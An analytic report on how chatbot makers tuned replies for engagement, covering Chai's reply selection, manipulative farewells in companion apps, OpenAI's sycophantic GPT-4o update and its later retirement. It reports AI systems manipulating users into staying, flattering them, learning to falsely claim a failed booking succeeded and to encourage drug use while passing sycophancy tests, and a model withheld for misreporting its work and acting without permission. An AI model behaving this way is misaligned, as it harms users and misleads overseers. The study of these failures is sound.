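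The main label recorded whether the user kept chatting. In one version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight would be labelled 1 and the last two 0. A second label recorded whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply, which suggested dissatisfaction. A third used the star ratings that the app occasionally requested.

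Next, the researchers trained a second, much smaller model on millions of labelled replies. It estimated the chance that a candidate reply *r* would keep the user talking, given the recent conversation *h*. This estimate was the reward signal, *R*(*r*) = *P*(*y* = 1 | *r*, *h*), where *y* = 1 means that the reply is engaging.

The last step happened during live chats. For each message from a user, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, the smaller model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself didn't change. Choosing from 16 candidates lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but Chai stayed with four because more candidates needed more computing power and slowed the replies. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

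In A/B tests, the method lengthened the average conversation, measured by the number of user messages, by up to 70%. A 30-day test compared three versions with a chatbot that had no selection:

| What the smaller model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
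| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative. If 10% of users would normally have come back on day 30, the best version would have brought back about 13%.

When Chai selected replies only to prolong the chat, conversations lengthened the most but retention rose the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected raised retention by twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations. A company that cares about retention therefore has some commercial reason not to pursue length alone. But combining the two goals raised retention the most, so Chai had no reason to ignore length either.

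Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, and they treat longer chats as evidence of enjoyment. Like other engagement measures, their labels don't distinguish enjoyment from compulsion. Asking users to rate replies did little to correct this. About 84% of rated replies received the top score of four stars, and selecting replies by predicted ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. Chai could gain far more from data on users' behavior than from their ratings.

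Chai's case shows how easily a company can turn a commercial measure into a rule for choosing every reply, though it isn't an example of competitive erosion, because Chai didn't remove a protection. Chai published its models and the data behind them, so rivals could copy the method at little cost. A rival that didn't copy it would have had a fair idea of how much engagement it was giving up.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

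*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye gives the app a last chance to keep the user chatting, so the researchers tested how six companion apps responded.

Researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies and looked for attempts to keep the user from leaving. Some replies complained that the user was going too soon or suggested that the companion would suffer. Others hinted at a secret, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

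| App | Share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31%. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can respond gracefully when a user says goodbye.

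It is harder to say why the others didn't. The researchers point out that these apps earn more when people stay longer. But advertising doesn't explain the ranking, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads and Chai had the lowest rate of the three. Chai's low rate is surprising because the company had published a method for prolonging conversations. A clingy reply also doesn't prove that anyone at the company planned it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a model playing a possessive lover may beg the user to stay because that suits the part. Even so, a company that tested how its app responded to goodbyes before launch would have noticed replies this common.

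To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers built a companion and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

All five manipulative replies kept participants in the chat longer than a polite farewell did. After the polite farewell, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement increased by up to 14-fold, though these message averages imply nearly 16-fold.

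People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, while other replies made them angry enough to answer back. In a sample of participants who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. After the chatbot told one participant that they weren't allowed to go, they offered to come back after eight that evening. Guilt had no measurable effect, but participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. Knox and colleagues cite long-term Replika users who felt guilt and shame about abandoning a companion.

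In the final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, criticise it to others and consider the company legally liable, even though an engagement dashboard would count the extra messages as a success. Needy and coercive replies had the strongest effects. Companies therefore have a reason to drop the crudest tactics even without regulation, but less reason to stop promising users one more thing as they leave, which kept people talking longest and drew few objections.

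## The flattering GPT-4o update and its withdrawal, spring 2025

Chai used people's reactions to pick the best of four replies, whereas OpenAI used them to train the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that they began baiting it for fun. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

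### How OpenAI made the update

OpenAI described its training and testing in a postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text. They first train it on example answers written by people or existing models.

Next comes reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter people or agree with them all the time.

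The finished candidate then goes through several checks. OpenAI tests it offline with fixed questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and also evaluates its personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. In what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff chat with the model to see whether it feels right. Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test and records users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they use the model.

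The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. One improved the use of memory, another added fresher data, and a third introduced a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### How approval can outweigh candour

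Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. User approval gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

- Candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- Flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

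The flattering answer scores higher once 0.6*w* is more than 0.2, which means once approval has more than one third of the weight.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Changes that look harmless one at a time can together make training favour flattery. If approval starts with 20% of the weight and two changes each add eight percentage points, training still favours the candid answer after either change alone. Both together bring the weight to 36%, and training starts to favour flattery. This happens in the example even though nobody has told the model to flatter and the main signal rewards candour throughout.

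The postmortem doesn't give the actual weights, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Staff also pointed to other causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, blaming the system message, the written instructions a model receives before each conversation. Joanne Jang, the head of the Model Behavior team, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. OpenAI first responded by rewriting the system message. But its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later noted that such rewrites affect a model's answers less than training does, so training was probably the larger cause.

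In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown how badly this kind of training can go. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small, well-behaved language model on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users described an urge to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to encourage them because they approved of such replies.

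The harm was also hard to detect. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than they had before training. The users were AI models, and the researchers had set some of them up to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how often this happens with real people. It does suggest that a chatbot could pass a general test for flattery and still harm a few vulnerable users.

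### The decision to release HH

Engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One version, known inside the company as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH praised users too much and pushed too hard to keep conversations going. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Managers released HH despite the team's objections.

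OpenAI described a milder warning in its postmortem. It wrote that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on tests. That is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy. If the employees are right, some of OpenAI's staff had correctly identified the fault before the launch. In both accounts, the company trusted its test results over its testers' doubts, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

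The A/B test was a poor way to settle the argument. Engineers had trained HH partly on users' approval, which the test also measured, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. The test was also bound to miss harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of its users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In an A/B test of 100,000 people, that would be 150 users, far too few to noticeably change an average.

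OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system message that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman wrote that free users had the old version back and that he hoped paying users would have it later that day, Fortune reported.

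### Why the restored version also flattered

OpenAI went back to GG, a version it had released on March 27, which also flattered people. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have returned to an older version, but it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that carries reporting from The Wall Street Journal, wrote in February 2026 that the model had remained sycophantic after the rollback.

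Signs of trouble also appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received many odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide that month.

The most likely reason for GG's flattery is that OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on what users liked long before it added the thumbs-up signal. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described the method in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, published in The Wall Street Journal. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and asked which they preferred. Engineers trained the model on these choices and called the approach LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

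Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, took OpenAI's postmortem to mean that thumbs-up data had never before shaped the model in this way. He wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) that this surprised him, because the company had been collecting the data for a couple of years. Even if the thumbs-up signal was new, other signals already rewarded popular answers. Removing it left those older sources of flattery in place.

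GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. OpenAI adjusted the restored version's system message, but in its sycophancy tests that summer, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of its successor scored 0.052. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Case reports can't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused. But many people used the withdrawn update for only a few days and the restored version for several months, so an account of the harm that ends at the rollback leaves out most of the exposure.

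### What OpenAI already knew about its heaviest users

A month before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had published evidence from two studies with the MIT Media Lab that heavy use is correlated with emotional dependence.

The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. The link was strongest for emotional dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 compared with 0.03 for loneliness.

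The researchers didn't assign how long anyone chatted, so they can't say that longer use caused any of this. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about people who chat for hours.

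For the second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. These were 1,743 "power users", who had been among the day's top 1,000 senders of voice messages at least once, and 2,333 randomly chosen voice users. Few conversations had any emotional content, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of it. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by a change in its voice or personality. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so those who answered may not be typical.

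*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, noted that averages across the whole platform can hide what happens to such a small group. That was a useful warning for anyone about to judge a model by an A/B test. The studies didn't test flattery and couldn't have shown that HH was harmful. The expressive voice, the closest thing in them to a warmer chatbot, didn't lead to worse results than the others. But the studies gave OpenAI a reason to ask who was coming back more often, and why, before counting more frequent returns as a success. The company acknowledged in its postmortem that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its launch process.

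### Competition or a measurement failure

Most of the direct evidence about HH points to a measurement failure. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and its A/B test favoured a flattering model. After complaints, the company withdrew HH even though its tests had shown that the model made users more likely to return each day. OpenAI was also protecting its reputation, but a company determined to keep every extra user would probably have tried to repair HH without withdrawing it.

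OpenAI's choice of what to measure had a commercial side. It could have had a sycophancy test by 2025, as Anthropic did, but had instead built dashboards showing how much each version of GPT-4o added to daily active users. Staff heard about the gains in company meetings. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that training on user preferences had produced a "wow" bump in those figures. Some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

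OpenAI competed with its rivals on LM Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user preferences barely improved on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company entered one anonymously on LM Arena, people loved it, and engineers kept using the method. GG ranked second on its release, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*). A leaderboard rank matters only to a company with rivals, so competition helps explain why OpenAI trained on user preferences.

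No published message shows anyone choosing HH because of a competitor, and nobody seems to have set out to weaken the limit on flattery, so it's hard to call the release of HH competitive erosion. The decision to keep GG is more suspicious, because OpenAI left it as the default for months even though Altman had publicly acknowledged its flattery. The company accepted a known fault to keep improvements in maths and coding, where it competes with rivals. But users also reasonably want those improvements, and going back to an older version would have taken them away from everyone.

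### What became of the promises

OpenAI made a series of promises in its two explanations. Its later publications and press reports show what happened to most of them.

| Promise in spring 2025 | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test models for sycophancy before launch | Testing in place by August 2025 |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | One prominent case, in September 2026 |
| Announce even subtle updates and list known limitations | Many announcements, few limitations |
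| Sometimes offer an opt-in "alpha" test before release | No mention in the release notes |
| Give staff's hands-on impressions more weight | Hard for outsiders to check |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight than quick feedback | Some changes in training, then renewed interest in quick feedback |
| Offer a choice of personalities | Available by November 2025 |

Of its promises, OpenAI most fully kept the one about sycophancy tests. When it trained GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal. In the earlier example with 40% of the weight on approval, a penalty of 0.1 for flattery would lower the flattering answer's score from 0.72 to 0.62, and the candid answer would score higher, at 0.68. In early tests with real users, OpenAI found that GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. These are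 the company's own measurements, and if its scoring misses some kind of flattery, a model can improve its score without becoming more candid in that respect.

OpenAI has since widened its tests. In October 2025 it added checks for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. In March 2026 it tried a method in which, before release, the new model writes a new final reply to real conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI described the method when it launched GPT-5.4 Thinking. This addresses one weakness of the 2025 tests, which were too narrow to catch how HH behaved with ordinary users.

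OpenAI partly kept its promise to communicate better. The notes for HH had mentioned only "subtle changes" to how it responded. In June 2025 OpenAI said it was withdrawing a week-old update to another model, o4-mini, after its monitoring tools flagged more problem content, and it listed known faults in a voice update. But the entries on ChatGPT's tone in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for January to May 2026 describe improvements and list no limitations. One from March 2026 announced fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the hooks that companion apps used when people said goodbye.

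Competition put the most visible pressure on the promise about user feedback. After the rollback, OpenAI treated sycophancy as an internal emergency, a "code orange", and changed its training to give user feedback less weight. Its October 2025 "Code Orange" was about growth. In December, as Google gained ground, Altman told staff in a memo that the first priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that the company should top LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues reported that by then he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

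The memo links this kind of training to competition with rivals more directly than anything known about the April decision. It doesn't show that flattery returned, because OpenAI now had a sycophancy score to weigh against users' approval. How well that works depends on how much weight each gets, which OpenAI still hasn't disclosed.

The clearest test of OpenAI's promise to block launches came in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

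Deception was on the 2025 list of behaviours that could stop a launch, so OpenAI was following its stated policy. It also gave up a model that was better than its earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. But customers have good reason to dislike an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so safety and popularity roughly aligned in this case, whereas they conflicted with HH. There is no public case yet of OpenAI holding back a model that users liked for its flattery.

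## Removing, restoring and retiring GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model for everyone logged in to ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and its main version scored about a third as high as GPT-4o on sycophancy. By August 12, after widespread protest, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users. Over the next six months, it repeatedly adjusted how warm its newer models were, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

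### A less flattering default

OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and said it used fewer emojis. Outside evaluators judged it safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, worked with a team of Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and giving advice that fitted the condition, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found a clear improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 did less well when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

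When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it could measure flattery but not emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote in GPT-5's system card that emotional reliance was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare, and that its tests were still immature. The launch figures therefore show that GPT-5 flattered people less, but not whether people would rely on it less.

Users could also pick one of four new personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe Listener as "warm and laid-back" and the default as "clear, neutral, and adaptable". Someone who missed GPT-4o's warmth could try Listener, but it only changed the style of GPT-5's responses, and few people would have mistaken it for the old model.

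### Five days without GPT-4o

Complaints filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. GPT-5 automatically chose a fast or slower model for each question, and some people who had lost a working tool suspected that it was sending them to the cheaper option. Others had lost a confidant, and a post by someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes.

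On August 10, Altman said that GPT-4o would come back. He wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been "a mistake". By August 12 every paying user could select GPT-4o again, while free users stayed on GPT-5.

The reversal was limited. OpenAI kept the less flattering model as the default and restored GPT-4o only for paying users who looked for it. Those users were also the ones whose cancellations would have cost OpenAI revenue.

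No published message from that week shows OpenAI worrying about a rival. The company also backed down in a dispute that had little to do with wellbeing features. On August 7 it announced it would retire ChatGPT's older voice mode in 30 days, but on September 9 it kept the mode because it was "special to some folks". OpenAI seems to have been generally reluctant to remove things that users were attached to.

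People had formed such attachments to other models too. On August 2, about 200 people had gathered in a San Francisco warehouse to hold a funeral for Claude 3, one of Anthropic's older models. Anthropic had given two months' notice of the model's retirement.

OpenAI then made GPT-5's default personality warmer on August 15, because users had found it too reserved and professional. Its responses would now include phrases like "Good question" or brief acknowledgments of the user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

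The distinction between friendliness and flattery is reasonable, since a friendly reply can still point out a weakness. But a chatbot that calls every question a good one also flatters people a little, so the result depends on what the tests count as flattery. OpenAI gave no scores for the update.

OpenAI later published figures on problems that a flattery test would miss. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the warmer August 15 version of GPT-5 with one from October 3, which the company had improved with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that this work cut the share of responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The comparison leaves out the cooler August 7 version, so it can't show whether the added warmth had made any of these problems worse.

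### What the protesters wanted

The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14. Two researchers at Syracuse University read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both.

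Some users had named GPT-4o and believed that no other model could be the same person. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow.

Lai also found that 28% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model at all used the language of rights, choice or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, the share was 52%. The language of grief and friendship showed no such pattern.

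This result is partly unsurprising, because people who feel forced into something are already close to complaining about their rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and 59% of them fitted none of the researchers' categories. Still, the analysis suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model. Warning users and keeping both models available for a time might have reduced that anger without making GPT-5 more flattering.

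Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* similarly argues that, in the wider debate, many critics objected to GPT-5's performance and to losing their choice of model, while Altman and GPT-5's supporters attributed the reaction mainly to emotional attachment. The August backlash is therefore poor evidence that people wanted flattery. OpenAI had changed the tone, the quality of the answers and the choice of models on the same day, and people disliked different changes.

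### The changes that followed

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner, and the rules behind it, until it retired GPT-4o. In the table, a warmer default counts as a slight loosening because it gives people more encouragement to treat the chatbot as a friend. The evidence for this is weak. In OpenAI's month-long trial with MIT, people who used a more expressive voice did no worse than the others.

| Date | Change | Effect on protection |
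|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | Adds |
| August 12 | GPT-4o returns for paying users | Loosens, for those who choose it |
| August 15 | GPT-5's default tone becomes warmer | Loosens slightly |
| October 3 | GPT-5 becomes better at recognising distress | Adds |
| October 27 | Model Spec gains a section on real-world ties | Adds |
| November 12 | GPT-5.1 has a more conversational default and more preset tones | Loosens slightly and gives users more choice |
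| December 18 | Model Spec gains principles for users under 18 | Adds |
| December 19 | Users can adjust warmth and enthusiasm | Hands the choice to users |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2's default tone becomes more conversational | Loosens slightly |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2's tone becomes more measured | Adds slightly |
| February 13 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Adds |

The October addition to the Model Spec, "Respect real-world ties", addresses emotional reliance by discouraging language or behaviour that could isolate users or make them dependent on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness.

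OpenAI gave the section "root" status, the highest level of authority in the Model Spec, so neither developers nor users can override it. For example, if a user asks ChatGPT to act jealous whenever she mentions her friends, the rule should still apply, however warm a tone she has chosen. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but a model can fall short of it. The new tests for emotional reliance, which OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, are a partial check on whether models follow the rule.

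According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Model Spec also commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That would rule out Chai's method of choosing replies simply because they prolong a chat. But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and it could classify a user's daily evening visits either way.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November with a warmer default and new tones, including Friendly, Candid and Quirky. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, wrote that with more than 800 million users the company was "well past the point of one-size-fits-all". She also warned that some people might become attached to the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*. Having learned from August, OpenAI let paying users keep the previous version for three months.

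OpenAI added the warmth and enthusiasm settings in December, when some users were already complaining about the tone of the newly released GPT-5.2, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users who find ChatGPT gushing can turn the settings down. But people who want a companion are the most likely to turn the warmth up, and they are also the people a reserved default is most likely to protect.

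In January, OpenAI rewrote GPT-5.2's system message to make the model more conversational. Less than three weeks later, it made the model's tone "more measured and grounded". This February change would be hard to explain if competition had been steadily weakening the limits on warmth. It seems more likely that OpenAI was searching for the right tone.

### The Code Orange message

In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax ChatGPT's restrictions, including by letting adults have erotic conversations. The same month, Turley sent the "Code Orange" message about competitive pressure, in which he complained that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

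OpenAI had reason to worry about Google. Schechner and colleagues reported that Google released an image generator called Nano Banana a few weeks after GPT-5's launch, and that its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store.

If ChatGPT had about 100 million daily users, as Fortune later estimated, meeting the 5% target would have required 5 million more daily users. Pleasing GPT-4o's remaining devoted users couldn't have produced that increase, which suggests that OpenAI needed the default model to appeal to far more people. In November it released a default with a warmer tone.

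This is the best evidence that competition influenced ChatGPT's personality in these months. It isn't proof, because OpenAI had begun making GPT-5 warmer in August in response to complaints, and GPT-5.1 was probably well under way by the time Turley wrote. Competition may have added urgency to a change the company already wanted to make.

Also in October, OpenAI improved GPT-5's handling of distress and wrote the rule on real-world ties. It was trying to discourage dependence on ChatGPT and to get more people to use it every day. The two goals are compatible if warmth brings people back without making them dependent. OpenAI had only just added the tests that could show whether it does.

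### The code red memo

Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on December 1. He said it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2025), and delayed other projects, including advertising. He wanted to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Newsday. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reported daily calls and temporary transfers between teams, and that Turley said the aim was to make ChatGPT feel "more intuitive and personal".

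The memo leaves little doubt that OpenAI was responding to competition. Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI on LM Arena, and in the same memo Altman called for better use of user signals. According to Schechner and colleagues, he planned to end the code red after releasing another model in January with better images, more speed and "a better personality". OpenAI's release notes list no new main model that month, but they include the rewrite that made GPT-5.2 more conversational.

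OpenAI's response to this pressure was less uniform than the memo might suggest. It released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, when executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. The executives hoped it would appeal especially to coding and business customers, and some users found it too cold. Competition also led OpenAI to postpone ads, which would have given it another reason to prolong conversations. The pressure to release quickly is well documented, but no published part of the memo contains an instruction to relax limits on flattery or emotional reliance.

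### The final retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any such step, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). In October 2025, he had also promised to keep the model available to paying adults. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until April 3. When OpenAI announced the retirement of o3, a less popular model, in May 2026, it gave 90 days' notice.

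OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. While removing GPT-4o, its most flattering model, OpenAI promised in the same announcement to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" in its newer models.

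OpenAI's 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was, because it includes free users, who couldn't select the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the figure at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. If OpenAI was counting against its 800 million weekly users, it would be 800,000 people. Those totals would be 0.2% to 1.6% of roughly 50 million subscribers.

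More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he cried when he heard it was being retired. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relayed his account from The Wall Street Journal, along with a former family therapist's fear that the loss could lead to suicides. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that losing it could feel like losing a friend.

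The protesters also had a good argument about fairness. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in 2024 with a warm, flirtatious voice, and Altman had posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. In a press release, the #keep4o community said that selling a model on companionship and then treating the resulting bond as dangerous was a bait-and-switch. The group described GPT-4o as an accessibility aid and said 75% of users reported more contact with other people because of it. That figure comes from the model's supporters, so it can't represent ChatGPT's users in general, but some of those supporters may well have benefited.

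In its announcement, OpenAI gave falling use as the reason for retiring GPT-4o and didn't mention harm. But the Journal reported that officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. Early in February a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

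The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o. That alone doesn't prove GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models, because it had been the default in the most popular chatbot for over a year. But it had also scored worse than GPT-5 on flattery and handling mental health problems, so OpenAI's officials had good reason for their preference.

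OpenAI can't have retired GPT-4o for safety alone, because developers could still use it through the company's programming interface. Some devoted users began using that interface to build their own copies, which would lack ChatGPT's safeguards, including the one that automatically passes sensitive messages to another model. Few people would go to such trouble, though, so the retirement probably still reduced the number of people exposed to GPT-4o.

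### Why the second removal held

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, most of its users talked to that model, and the company couldn't know how many would leave. Altman said that month that he would watch how many people used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep it. By February 2026, OpenAI had six months of figures, and very few people were using the model. If they had all paid $20 a month and all cancelled, OpenAI would have lost between $24 million and $192 million a year, but most would probably have stayed.

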